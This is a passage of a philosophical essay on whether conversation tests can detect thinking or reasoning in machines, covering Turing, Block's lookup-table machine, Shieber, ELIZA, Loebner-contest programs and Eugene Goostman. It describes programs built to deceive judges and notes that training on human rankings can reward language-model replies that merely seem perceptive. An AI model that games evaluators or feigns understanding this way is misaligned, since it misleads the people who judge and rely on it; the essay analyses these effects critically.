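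Turing's second objection to prepared answers concerns how the machine acquires them. He hoped that machines would learn from experience as children do. In a lecture of about 1951, which Abramson quotes, he said that arranging a machine's experiences so that they built up a structure chosen in advance would be a "gross form of cheating", almost like hiding a man inside the machine. Abramson interprets such remarks as requiring that a thinking machine be unpredictable even to someone who has its program. An interrogator at a teleprinter cannot check this and has to rely on follow-up questions, unless somebody also examines the machine.

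### Descartes and Turing compared

| | Descartes | Turing |
|---|---|---|
| What is being detected | Thought or reason, which Descartes believes no arrangement of bodily parts can supply | Thinking, for which Turing substitutes success in the game |
| Who judges | Anyone who talks to the thing and watches what it does | An average interrogator, or in 1952 a jury |
| What a pass shows | That the speaker thinks, with practical certainty | That the machine thinks, or on Moor's reading that there is good evidence that it does |
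| What a failure shows | That the thing acts from the arrangement of its parts and lacks reason | Little, since a machine might think and still not seem human |
| Whether action is tested | Yes, in the second test | No, because the text link keeps it out |
| How rote reply is excluded | People can say too many different things for a machine to hold an answer to each | The interrogator builds new questions on earlier answers |

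Descartes could treat failure as decisive because he believed that even the dullest human being passes his tests. Turing could not assume that every thinker would pass his. He observed that a man pretending to be a machine would do very badly, because slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once. Similarly, a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking and yet converse quite unlike a person. Turing called this objection very strong, but answered that it need not trouble anyone if a machine did play the game well. He therefore treated passing as sufficient for thinking but not necessary. Copeland compares passing to breathing unaided, which shows that someone is alive, although a patient on a ventilator is alive too.

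Turing's test is also harder than Descartes's in a way that has nothing to do with reasoning, because the machine must hide abilities that people lack. Descartes would have had no reason to fail a machine for adding two large numbers instantly and correctly, since that is a suitable answer, but the same answer would probably expose the machine in the imitation game.

### Moor's reading

Turing called the game a criterion, though readers have often taken him to be defining thinking as success in it. IEEE Spectrum reports that he said on the radio in 1952, "I don't want to give a definition of thinking". Such a definition would also mean that anything that thinks must be able to succeed in the game, which Turing denied.

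The philosopher James Moor proposed another reading in *An Analysis of the Turing Test* (1976). According to Abramson, Moor treats passing the test as inductive evidence that a machine thinks, a conclusion that remains open to scientific scrutiny. People reason this way about one another. A teacher who hears a pupil explain a proof in her own words and answer objections has good grounds for thinking that she understands it. If the teacher then discovers that the pupil was wearing an earpiece, the teacher no longer has those grounds, even though everything the pupil said was correct.

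The difference matters for imagined machines that pass the test without thinking, such as the philosopher Ned Block's, which looks up every reply in a vast stored list. One such machine would refute a definition of thinking as passing the test, even if nobody could build it. It would weaken the evidence from a pass only to the extent that the machine being tested might work that way. Moor's reading is more useful to a tester because it lets the tester ask how often an imitator would pass. On his reading, a pass is "sufficient" in the sense that it justifies a belief that later discoveries could overturn.

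Proudfoot offers another reading, in which a machine thinks if people in the game respond to it as a thinking thing. Turing's 1948 remark that intelligence is an emotional concept supports this reading. Proudfoot's reading makes the interrogator's response part of what thinking is, whereas Moor treats that response as a measurement that can be wrong. Clever Hans's admirers mistakenly responded to him as a horse that could calculate, which suggests that Moor's account is better, at least for reasoning.

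### Objections to the game

Keith Gunderson, in *The Imitation Game* (1964), argued that success at one game does not amount to thinking, because thinking covers many abilities and the game displays one of them. He imagined a different game, in which the interrogator puts a foot through a hole in the wall and has to say whether a man or a woman stepped on it. If a device that drops a rock replaced one player, it might mislead the interrogator as often as the player did, but nobody would conclude that rocks can imitate. Gunderson also compared Turing to a salesman who calls a vacuum cleaner all-purpose and then demonstrates only that it picks up dust.

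Stepping on a foot, however, is a single act, while a conversation can cover chess, arithmetic, poetry and most other subjects. Daniel Dennett therefore thought that success in the game implies success at an indefinite number of other tasks. He called this the quick-probe assumption and, as Abramson reports, held that it fails only when somebody illegitimately restricts the test. This answers Gunderson for abilities that show in words, but much less so for practical ones, since a witness may explain how to mend a puncture yet be unable to find the hole. The answer also depends on the interrogator using the freedom the rules allow, because five minutes of talk about the weather tests very little of what a reasoner can do.

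Robert French, in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), argued that the game tests for human experience rather than intelligence in general. His interrogator first asks ordinary people to rate, for example, how well the invented word "Flugblogs" would do as the name of a breakfast cereal, and then asks the witnesses the same questions. People tend to give similar ratings because they share many half-conscious associations, built up by living in a human body among other people. French thought that the interrogator could therefore identify a machine without that history, however intelligent it was. He compared the game to a test for flight devised by islanders who have seen only seagulls fly. An object passes their test only if they cannot tell it from a seagull on radar, so a helicopter fails even though it can fly.

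The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Turing claimed only that a machine's conversing as people do is good grounds for crediting it with intelligence like ours, not that every intelligent thing can converse this way. The helicopter's failure therefore doesn't count against his claim. That is right, but French's argument still shows that an interrogator can win the game without learning anything about reasoning. The cereal question is an excellent way to identify the machine but almost useless for testing whether it can reason. There is also less reason now to share French's confidence that machines would fail such questions, because people's writing reflects many of their associations, and a machine trained on enough of it may pick them up without having the experiences that produced them.

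The remaining complaint is that the game rewards deception. A machine that refused to lie would lose as soon as somebody asked whether it was a machine. Gonçalves replies that Turing understood imitation as a mathematical idea, going back to his 1936 work on one machine reproducing the behaviour of another, and that this idea did not permit tricks. He points to the remark about cheating, and to a passage in the 1950 paper where Turing expects human fallibility to emerge naturally from teaching, without special coaching. Gonçalves concludes that a machine specially prepared for the test is not a valid player.

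Turing's other statements do not fit this defence well. In the 1950 paper the machine introduces errors calculated to confuse the interrogator, and in 1952 he allowed it "all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like". The game rewards deception, and some of that deception is easy to program. A routine that waits 30 seconds and omits one carry would produce the wrong sum in Turing's example without understanding why a person might make that mistake. The oral examination avoids this problem because the candidate has no human rival and need not hide that it is a machine. An examiner who knows this can still ask it why nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day.

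## Thought experiments about a perfect imitator

Follow-up questions expose a script when they reach a remark for which its writer prepared no reply. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine with a script that had no such gaps, so it could respond sensibly to anything typed to it for an hour. He used the machine to argue that whether something is intelligent depends partly on what goes on inside it, so behaviour alone cannot settle the question. By "intelligent" he meant having thought or reason at all, so his argument applies directly to reasoning.

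### From passing a test to having a capacity

Block improved the behavioural definition of intelligence before attacking it. The crudest version defines intelligence as passing the Turing test, which means the test cannot be wrong. It then makes no sense to ask whether a machine passed by luck or a person failed because of a fever.

The next version defines intelligence as a disposition to pass the test, so a single result, such as a lucky pass or a failure during a fever, is only weak evidence either way. But the definition still relies on a judge. A sharp judge might recognise an intelligent machine by its machine-like style, and a gullible one might accept a mindless machine. Block thought it silly to make whether a machine thinks depend on how easily people are fooled. He therefore removed the judge and required sensible replies instead, granting for the sake of argument that behaviourists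 could define "sensible" without mentioning thought. The replies had to be sensible in answer to any remarks, "whatever they may be", so that the result did not depend on the questioner's skill.

Someone who reasons well may still lack the disposition to reply sensibly. A paralysed person cannot reply, and a prisoner under interrogation may pretend to be stupid. Block's final version therefore defines intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. A system has this capacity if it would reply sensibly under certain internal conditions, such as having working organs of speech and wanting to answer well. The prisoner has the capacity but chooses not to use it.

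Philosophers had already rejected behavioural definitions of pain, partly because a good enough actor could show every sign of pain without feeling any. Block designed his machine to imitate reasoning in the same way, without being able to reason. An actor seems not to be enough here, because it is hard to see how anyone could pretend to reason, on every subject and without a slip, unless they could reason.

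### The Aunt Bertha machine

Block starts with every string of sentences that a typist could type in an hour, of which there are finitely many. A large, well-funded team of programmers picks out the strings that read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might choose the ones that Block's Aunt Bertha would give at a teletype.

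The machine stores these conversations. When the interrogator types a sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the interrogator's next remark, it finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far and types the fourth sentence from one of them. Block also describes a more economical version in which the conversations form a tree. Each remark leads to one stored reply, and each reply has a branch for every remark that might follow it.

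Because the machine looks up the whole conversation so far, it can refer back to earlier remarks. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, gives the example of a judge who says his name is Pradeep and that he will ask about it later. When he does, the machine gives the right name without having recorded it anywhere, because the programmers wrote it into the branch the conversation has reached. A judge called Michio would have gone down another branch, with "Michio" in the same place, and the tree needs a branch for every name a judge could type.

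### Why Block looks inside

The machine satisfies the improved definition, but Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for that very conversation. Block compares the machine with a two-way radio, which also gives sensible replies without thinking of them. The machine has a capacity to reply that the radio lacks, because its programmers finished their work before the interrogator arrived, whereas the person at the other end of a radio has to hear the question first.

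He also describes a man called Jones who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones plays the first grandmaster's opening move against the second, then plays the second's reply against the first, and so on, so the grandmasters are really playing each other. Anyone who discovers the method will stop treating the games as evidence that Jones is clever, even though every move was excellent. So we ordinarily judge intelligence partly by how someone produces a performance.

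Block thinks the machine lacks intelligence because it only matches strings, not because its answers came from its programmers. If a cosmic accident had produced the same table without any programmers, the machine would be no more intelligent. He suggests that intelligence requires a certain richness of processing, perhaps including the use of general principles for learning and solving problems, but he admits that he cannot say exactly what this richness is. His argument needs only one clear case without it, just as a definition of life that counted paper clips as living things would be wrong even if nobody had a better one.

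Block's conclusion, which he calls psychologism, rules out at least one way of producing sensible replies as unintelligent, but allows that many others may be intelligent. It does not require every intelligent being to work the way people do. Block imagines Martians who trade with us and write for our journals, but turn out to have very different psychological mechanisms. Denying their intelligence for that reason would be chauvinism.

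Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. He concludes that the example supports a version of behaviourism, and cites Wittgenstein's view that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside. One obvious fault in the machine's behaviour is that it has nothing to say once the hour is over. Block answers a similar objection by saying that people have limits too, and that nobody could pass a test lasting five hundred years. But a person who has talked sensibly for an hour can usually continue for another minute, which the machine cannot do. Within the hour, all its replies are sensible by stipulation, so a behaviourist has to point to something it would do in other circumstances.

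### Could the table be intelligent?

McDermott questions the claim that the table lacks intelligence, which Block and most of his readers consider obvious. He suspects they imagine a clerk looking up answers and judge the clerk, when they should judge the whole table. He also describes a way to make the table without anyone composing the replies.

Suppose somebody had a program of manageable size that modelled a person well enough to pass the test. It reads each remark, works out a reply and updates its record of what it believes. Because the test lasts an hour and the number of possible remarks is finite, another program could rewrite the first one mechanically. It would compute the original's reply to every possible opening remark and what the original would then believe, then do the same for every possible second remark, and so on to the end of the hour. The computed replies would already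 reflect every effect the beliefs could have, so the rewriting program could delete the record of beliefs. This would leave a huge list of instructions to print a certain reply if the judge had typed certain remarks, which is Block's table.

Compilers, which translate programs into a form that a computer can run, routinely make small changes of this kind to save time. None of the changes would affect the replies. McDermott asks at which step an intelligent program would cease to be intelligent, and finds no plausible answer. He concludes that if the original had mental states then so does the table, though he leaves conscious experience aside. His argument assumes that a program can model a human mind. He accepts that it will not persuade people who deny this, but points out that they do not need Block's machine to show that a program could pass without thinking.

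The lack of a sharp boundary is weak support for McDermott's conclusion. A bald man is different from a man with a full head of hair, even though no single hair makes the difference. A second problem is that the original program's reasoning would take place while the table was being made, because the rewriting program has to compute how the original would react to a conversation in order to fill in that branch. Similarly, someone who draws up a multiplication table works out 7 × 8 once, and people who consult the table later do no multiplying. McDermott refuses to count a table written by a team of actors, because it would merely transmit their thoughts after a delay, but his own table seems to do the same with the thoughts of the original program. The finished table does not reason, since it works nothing out and has no reply for a situation that its makers left out.

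### How long a table could last

One objection to Block's machine is that nobody could build it. Block quotes the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes, admittedly at random, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 such sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. McDermott allows the judge up to 500 characters per turn, mostly in common words, and calculates that each turn has about 10³⁶⁷ possible remarks. He puts the size of the tree for the whole hour at about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰.

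Descartes would have called such a machine morally impossible. Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is.

A tester wants to know whether the machine being tested could be a lookup table. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that Block's machine is logically possible but argues that quite short conversations can rule it out in practice. He borrows from computer science the interactive proof, in which one party convinces another of something by answering unpredictable questions, and the chance of error shrinks rapidly as the number of questions grows.

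The first step is to infer a general capacity from a sample. Shieber compares this to throwing darts at random at a black board with a red region. If 75 out of 100 darts land in the red, the red region probably covers about three quarters of the board. Suppose we count a machine as able to converse if it would reply sensibly to more than half of all possible sequences of remarks. If a tester chooses k sequences at random, the probability that a machine without this capacity would reply sensibly to at least 75% of them is less than e^(−k/16). This is about 1 in 500 for 100 sequences and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

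The second step is to work out how much storage a table of replies would need. A table covering only the 100 sequences in the sample could be small, but the tester now has good evidence that the machine would have replied sensibly to more than half of all the sequences, including those nobody tried, and a table needs a separate entry for each. To count them, Shieber uses the mathematician Claude Shannon's estimate that English carries about one bit of information per character. In effect, each extra character doubles the number of things the interrogator might plausibly have typed, so L characters of questions require about 2ᴸ entries. A table that covered only half of the possibilities would need half as many entries, so the same storage could handle questions just one character longer. Covering only one in a thousand would allow about ten more characters.

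The size of the universe therefore limits how long a conversation the table could cover. Shieber first supposes that every cube of space 10⁻³⁵ metres across could hold one bit, which gives a generous limit of 10²⁰⁰ bits for the universe. At one bit per entry, that is enough for about 670 characters of questions, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say aloud. Research on gravity suggests that the information a region can hold depends on its surface area, not its volume. This lowers the limit to about 10¹²⁰ bits, or 2³⁹⁹, enough for 399 characters, which is about 80 words or 24 seconds of speech. The surface limit applies however finely matter can be divided, which counts against Block's suggestion that infinitely divisible matter might allow the tapes to fit inside a human head. Even if the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the table would cover only about four minutes of speech.

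The weakest part of this argument is Shieber's assumption that the tester draws sequences at random from all the possible ones, because people do not ask questions that way. If an interrogator asks the same fifty questions as everyone else, a table with fifty entries has a good chance of passing. The conclusion covers only the kinds of questions the interrogator might have asked, so it is strongest when the interrogator is hard to predict.

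Shieber points out that, for a related reason, a transcript of a successful test should convince only the interrogator. Nobody else can be sure that the interrogator chose the questions freely, and a machine's makers can produce an impressive conversation by keeping to topics it handles well. He also gives a six-line program that can pass two tests at once by sending each judge's remarks to the other, as Jones did with the grandmasters. A pass is therefore evidence about the whole system that produced the replies, which may include a person.

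Block had considered amending the definition to require that an intelligent system avoid this exponential growth, and Dennett favoured the change. Block replied that adopting it would concede his point, because it sets a condition on what goes on inside the system. Shieber agrees that the condition is internal, but argues that behaviour can show whether a machine meets it. He seems to be right, since Pfungst also used behaviour to learn about a hidden process when he worked out from Clever Hans's taps where the horse got its answers.

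### A table the size of a language model

The same calculation is easy to do for a language model. The largest model in Meta's Llama 3.1 family, released in 2024, has 405 billion weights. At 16 bits per weight, it holds

405 × 10⁹ × 16 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹² bits,

which is a little less than 2⁴³. If all of this storage were a table with one-bit entries, it would cover about 43 characters of questioning, the length of "How would you get a piano up three flights?" The answers could be only yes or no, which would not help much with the piano. A trillion times as much storage would add only about 40 characters.

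So a model of this size that replies sensibly to several paragraphs of freely chosen questions cannot rely on a complete table. It may still have memorised replies to common questions, but it must produce most of the rest in some other way.

### What a compact program might be doing

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle used his Chinese room thought experiment to argue, more broadly, that manipulating symbols is never enough for understanding, however well a program does it. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for answering strings of Chinese symbols with other strings. The answers are fluent, but the person understands none of them. No behavioural result could refute Searle's conclusion, because the thought experiment assumes that the behaviour is perfect. McDermott objects that Searle, like those who judge the clerk and not the table, mistakes one part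 of the system for the whole. Block also disagrees with Searle, because he thinks some systems that manipulate symbols are intelligent. A tester can investigate whether a machine works out its replies or looks them up without settling whether symbols alone can produce understanding.

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, describes another common reply to Searle. Critics say that the room thought experiment leads people to picture a simple program, such as a giant table, but that a table that size could not exist. They argue that we could explain how a compact program conversed just as well only by supposing that it represented abstract concepts and could learn and reason. The judge's name is a small example of why this reply is attractive. A program that stores the name in one place and prints it when asked doesn't need separate branches for Pradeep,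 Michio and everyone else, and it also works for names that its makers never thought of. Aaronson finds the reply extremely interesting, but is reluctant to say that whether something has a mind depends on the difference between a compact program and a vast table.

Aaronson uses the lookup table mainly to answer people who say that no computer could pass the Turing test. The physicist Roger Penrose, following the philosopher John Lucas, argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that mathematicians can recognise truths that no computer following fixed rules could. Aaronson points out that any realistic conversation is finite, so a finite table could reproduce a person's part in it. A theorem about what computers can do with unlimited time and memory therefore cannot show that computers must fail the test. Penrose would have to claim that every program capable of passing needs resources that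 grow exponentially with the length of the test, as the table's size does. Aaronson knew of no compelling evidence for that claim and saw little hope of proving it with the mathematics of the time. Language models are now evidence against it to the extent that they converse well, because they use the same fixed weights for long conversations as for short ones.

However, a compact program need not reason, just as an adding machine does not. Shieber claims only that Block's argument fails to show that passing the test is not enough for intelligence. Block suspected that a machine with a fairly small number of stored trees and some tricks might do as well as most people, because people in a long test get bored, misread questions and ramble. McDermott was sceptical, and complained that nobody had made a realistic proposal for shrinking the table much without solving the hard problems of language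 and knowledge.

Neither of them was writing about a system that learns patterns from trillions of words. If each pattern took up 10,000 bits, a figure chosen only for illustration, a model with 405 billion weights would have room for about 650 million of them. One pattern might connect questions about getting heavy furniture upstairs with advice to measure the staircase and hire movers. It would produce sensible replies to many questions that were not in the model's training text, whether about pianos, wardrobes or safes, and in almost any wording, but it would also wrongly recommend movers for a toy piano.

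## Why sensible replies are easy to imitate

A program can get by in conversation with far less than a table of answers to every remark, which would not fit in the universe, because the other person supplies much of the material for its replies. If a woman says, "My sister has moved to Leeds and I can't stop worrying about it," her remark provides the subject of a reply and most of the words. "Why does your sister's move worry you?" mostly repeats her remark as a question. "Is Leeds far away?" or "Go on" would also be acceptable, as would dozens of other replies, and a program that has no information about sisters or Leeds needs to find only one of them. A sum such as 17 times 23 has one right answer, which a program that can't multiply will almost certainly miss.

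Listeners also make up for what a reply lacks. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the program ELIZA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s, gave an example in his paper *ELIZA* (1966). If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient will not conclude that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. The patient assumes that the question has a purpose, and credits the psychiatrist with whatever knowledge and insight that purpose would require.

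Even a reply that doesn't fit can pass as a sign of character, because people change the subject when they are shy, rude, playful or tired. An evasive answer loses marks in an oral examination but usually has no penalty in casual talk. Weizenbaum (1967) argued in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* that how much understanding a conversation needs depends on its purpose. A stranger chatting at a bus stop needs very little, far less than a doctor asking about symptoms.

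### ELIZA on one remark

ELIZA follows a script, a list of keywords with rules attached to each. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitates a therapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who encouraged patients by reflecting their own words back to them. Weizenbaum chose this setting because a psychiatrist can appear to know almost nothing about the world. *ELIZA Reanimated* (Lane, Hay and colleagues, 2025) quotes his later remark that a psychiatrist may ask a patient about the San Francisco fishing fleet without anyone wondering why such a clever man knows nothing about it.

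In Weizenbaum's published sample conversation, the user types, "Well, my boyfriend made me come here." The published rules handle this remark as follows.

1. ELIZA reads from left to right, looking for keywords. It reaches the comma without finding one, so it throws away "Well".
2. It recognises "my" as a keyword. While reading, it also swaps pronouns, so that "my" becomes "your" and "me" becomes "you". The text is now "your boyfriend made you come here".
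3. The script links the word "my" to a store of remarks for later use. ELIZA copies the text, adds one of four stock openings at random, and stores the result. This time the opening is "Does that have anything to do with the fact that", and the altered sentence follows it.
4. It then looks for a reply to give now. The first template for "my" requires a family word, such as "mother" or "brother", somewhere after "your". The script does not list "boyfriend" as a family word, so this template fails.
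5. The second template accepts any text containing "your". Its first reply is simply "your" followed by the rest of the sentence, and ELIZA prints "Your boyfriend made you come here".

The same template has three more replies, one of which begins "Why do you say your", and ELIZA uses all three before it repeats the first reply. A user who keeps mentioning her boyfriend therefore does not get the same wording again straight away.

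This remark contains only one keyword. When there are several, ELIZA responds to the one with the highest rank. In the published script, "my" has rank 2 and "computer" has rank 50, so if the user had typed "My boyfriend made me talk to a computer", ELIZA would have replied, "Do computers worry you". Weizenbaum ranked words such as "everybody" above "I" because he thought that people who speak of everybody usually have someone particular in mind. He therefore built some of his own knowledge of people into the ranking, and ELIZA applies it whether or not it is true of the user.

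Twelve remarks after mentioning her boyfriend, the user types only "Bullies." ELIZA's script has no rule for this word. In such cases the program prints either one of four lines that suit almost anything, such as "Please go on", or the oldest remark in its store, depending on the state of a counter. Here it prints the stored remark, a question about whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come here. The boyfriend came up only because he was in the first remark with "my" in it, although the question reads like a therapist's insight connecting bullies with a man who makes her do things. ELIZA would have printed the same question in response to any other word without a rule, such as "Sandwiches".

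*Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers* (2024) divides this routine into local pattern matching and long-term memory. The memory is only a queue of altered sentences, and ELIZA never compares one sentence with another. If the user had typed "I have no boyfriend" in the meantime, the question about the boyfriend would still have been in the queue.

ELIZA was a small program. The largest script Weizenbaum reported had about 50 keywords. In December 2024, Lane and colleagues got an early version of the original code running again on a simulation of the computer it was written for. The code and its supporting functions came to about 2,600 lines. Even so, Weizenbaum wrote that some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. He said openly that one of its main objectives was to conceal its lack of understanding. Hay, in *Joseph Weizenbaum (1923-2008)*, compared a printout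 from March 1965 with the published script and concluded that Weizenbaum had improved this concealment step by step.

Weizenbaum also proposed a better test. He wrote that a teacher judges whether pupils understand by whether they can draw valid conclusions from what they hear, not just by whether they can keep a conversation going. His example is a man who says he is not married and later mentions his wife. A listener who understands will suspect that he is widowed or divorced, or perhaps confused. Neither remark contains the words "widowed" or "divorced", so an imitator cannot produce them by reusing the man's own words.

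### Contest programs and their excuses

In November 1991, the businessman Hugh Loebner's prize competition held a restricted imitation game in public. Each program had to talk about only one subject, and Discover (1992) reports that most specialized in subjects such as Burgundy wine or women's fashions. The winner, Joseph Weintraub's PC Therapist, entered under the heading "whimsical conversation", and five of the ten judges took it for a human being.

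Whimsy was a clever choice of subject because it is hard to think of a reply that would have shown that the program did not understand it. A joke about penguins would not answer a wine expert's question about tannin, but it would be on topic in a whimsical conversation. The rules also stopped judges from asking trick questions, and after the contest the programmer could not suggest any questions that would unmask his program without breaking the rules. One judge mistook a woman for a machine because she seemed to know more about Shakespeare than any human would.

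In *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, Shieber (1994) argued that the contest had no clear purpose and that its design prevented any useful outcome. The objection is sound if the purpose was to learn about machine intelligence. Turing's game was hard to prepare for because the interrogator could move from sonnets to chess. The contest removed most of that difficulty by restricting each program to one subject chosen by its programmer.

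After the organisers lifted the restriction in 1995, programs found other ways to cope. *Human-Computer Conversation* describes the 1997 winner, CONVERSE, as expressing strong views about a lesbian couple whom President Clinton had welcomed to the White House the night before. A program that expresses strong opinions can introduce topics itself, so the judge responds to remarks that its makers prepared. The 1998 winner posed as a 14-year-old girl stranded on a desert island and using the internet to call for help. A judge would not expect a frightened child to discuss economics, and she has an obvious reason to keep returning to the subject of her rescue.

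The most famous program with an excuse of this kind is Eugene Goostman. Its programmers gave it the character of a 13-year-old boy from Odessa, in Ukraine, who wrote English as a second language. His age excused gaps in his knowledge, and his nationality excused odd grammar and misunderstood questions. In June 2014 the program took part in the University of Reading's imitation game at the Royal Society in London. After five-minute conversations, a third of the 30 judges thought it was human. The organisers had based their pass mark on Turing's forecast, and required a program to be mistaken for a human more than 30% of the time, so they announced that it had passed the Turing test.

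Such a character raises the imitator's pass rate without making it any better at reasoning. A judge can counter this by asking questions that the character's background doesn't excuse it from answering. When Aaronson talked to the program online that month, he asked whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger. It replied that it couldn't choose just then, and asked where he was from. A boy who is still learning English might not know the word "shoebox", but he could easily answer the question once someone explained the word.

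### Learning the appropriate reply

Language models don't need an excuse of this kind. ELIZA's replies were sensible only where Weizenbaum had foreseen a kind of remark and written a rule for it. A language model learns to predict the next words in novels, interviews, letters and online discussions, where a remark is very often followed by a suitable reply, so predicting well requires it to get better at producing such replies. People's willingness to read understanding into ELIZA's replies helped the program only during the conversation. When a language model is trained further on answers that people have ranked, the same willingness can affect how it replies in later conversations, because a reply that merely seems perceptive to the people ranking it will also earn a high rank.

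The old ways of catching a program out now work much less well. A current model will usually notice when an unmarried man mentions his wife, and will offer the same explanations as Weizenbaum did. It may have worked them out, but it could also have learned how such conversations usually continue, since people often write about widowers and divorced men. Familiar kinds of follow-up questions have the same weakness, because the training text also contains answers to them.

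In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) dispute a claim by the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever that the impression of talking to someone soon fades with ELIZA but survives long conversations with language models. They argue that models can become less accurate over many turns, and that even a consistent conversation would not show that the impression is correct. Better performance might only strengthen the ELIZA effect, the habit of reading more understanding into a program than its workings justify.

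The objection is right about impressions, but it could be taken too far. ELIZA's conversations stop making sense as soon as a user contradicts herself, because ELIZA never compares two remarks. A model that deals with the contradiction must have some way of relating the two remarks. A longer conversation therefore rules out an imitator as simple as ELIZA, but not one that has learned from millions of conversations.

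### The gaming problem

In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Birch calls the general difficulty the gaming problem. He was writing about sentience, the capacity for feelings such as pain and pleasure. Researchers look for signs of pain in animals, such as tending a wound or giving up food to avoid being hurt. A crab that guards an injured claw did not learn to do so by reading about pain, but a language model has learned from countless descriptions of pain by people who felt it. It can therefore produce the words that go with pain whether or not it feels anything, and without any plan to deceive.

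Signs of reasoning can also be imitated. People who are working something out write "wait, that can't be right", go back a step, consider an objection and change their minds. All of this is in the training text, so a model can write like someone who is thinking even when it has not done the thinking.

The gaming problem makes these signs weaker evidence of reasoning, but not evidence against it. If reasoners and imitators write "wait, that can't be right" equally often, a tester who gave a model a 30% chance of reasoning should still give it 30% after reading those words. A student who saw the exam paper in advance may still know the subject, but her full marks no longer show that she does, so she should sit a different paper.

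Imitation is easier to detect in reasoning than in feeling. A tester cannot mark an answer to "Does it hurt?" as right or wrong. But reasoning is supposed to produce correct conclusions, and a tester can choose a problem whose correct answer differs from the one that usually follows similar wording. Copying the phrases of someone thinking hard will not help an imitator get that answer right.

### Chomsky's three features

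Another response is to look for something other than a sensible reply. Chomsky drew on Descartes, who accepted that a machine might cry out when touched but thought that human speech was free of such triggers. Carchidi's 2024 paper describes the three features of ordinary speech that Chomsky took from this tradition. Speech is unbounded, since people can form endless new sentences. It is stimulus-free, because circumstances may prompt a remark but do not determine it. It is also appropriate, because other people recognise that it suits the situation and might have said something similar themselves.

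All three properties (unbounded, stimulus-free and appropriate to the situation) have to occur together. A random sentence generator is unbounded and stimulus-free, but its sentences suit the situation only by chance. A smoke alarm sounds at appropriate times, but smoke determines when it sounds, and it has only one signal. Chomsky thinks that human speech is neither determined nor random, and that science may never explain how people use language.

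Chomsky used the idea of stimulus-freedom in 1959 against the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who held that features of the surroundings control what people say. If someone sees a red chair and says "red", Skinner would explain the word by the chair's colour; if they say "chair", he would explain it by the kind of object it is. But the same person might say "my grandmother had one of those". Chomsky objected that a theorist can name the controlling feature only after hearing the remark, so the theory predicts nothing.

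Carchidi applies the three features to current systems in *‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’* (2026). He distinguishes productivity, the power to form new structures from a given set of elements, from creativity, the free but appropriate use of that power. He argues that language models are productive but not creative. A model produces an output whenever it receives an input and does nothing otherwise, so an observer can always identify the stimulus before seeing the reply. Later models give more useful replies because developers have fitted them more closely to human purposes. He calls this functional appropriateness, the kind a tool has when it does its job.

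Carchidi extends the argument to agents, which are language models with software that lets them act and see the results. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, gathers information about a programming task, acts on it, checks the outcome and repeats the cycle until the job is done. Carchidi holds that the user's request still drives every step. He says the same of Moltbook, a social network for agents that opened in January 2026. It had more than 120,000 posts within days, some of them about a new religion called Crustafarianism. People had to register their agents and direct them to post, and a "heartbeat" function then prompted the agents at intervals to take part.

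This argument does not show that language models cannot reason. Carchidi's own examples include a model's disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which OpenAI published in 2026. He counts the disproof as productive but unfree, and says this would be true even if the model understood that the disproof was correct. A system could therefore reason well and still fail his criterion because it was responding to somebody's request. Descartes's test required a speaker only to reply suitably to whatever others said, not to start the conversation.

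### What would count as unprompted speech

A programmer can easily make a model speak without a request by attaching it to a timer that goes off at random. Carchidi rightly says that this is not enough, because the remarks must also suit the situation. But if a timer or a heartbeat counts as a prompt, it is hard to find anything in human life that would not. People have alarm clocks, get hungry, and from birth are never without sights, sounds and sensations. A man who suddenly says he ought to ring his mother may have smelled bread like hers a minute earlier without noticing.

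Human speech may therefore have causes that are merely hard to find. Clever Hans's questioners gave him signals without knowing it, and thirteen observers missed them. Carchidi answers that anyone who appeals to hidden causes is assuming that they exist, and that a complicated brain would not by itself explain why people's words suit their circumstances. He has a point, since nobody has traced an ordinary conversation to its causes. But to distinguish people from machines by freedom from causes, we would have to know that human speech has this freedom, and Carchidi leaves open that science may one day explain how people use language.

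The prompt also explains less about a model's reply than the argument suggests. An observer who sees the prompt can predict that the model will reply, but not what it will say. Nobody can predict from the words "Tell me a story" which story a model will write, just as nobody could predict the remark about the grandmother from the chair. Engineers with a record of the model's weights, the prompt and every random choice could in principle rerun the model and get the same story, which nobody can do with a person. This difference affects what we can find out about the two, but it does not show that one of them is free of causes.

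Agents that run for hours make the word "stimulus" even harder to apply. Suppose a shopkeeper asks an agent to find out why her website is slow. After four hours of reading records and running tests, it reports that the site's backups, which she hadn't mentioned, have been failing since March. Carchidi would say that her request and the data the agent found account for the report, and in a sense they do. But a technician she hired might notice the same problem, and her instructions and the same data would account for his report equally well.

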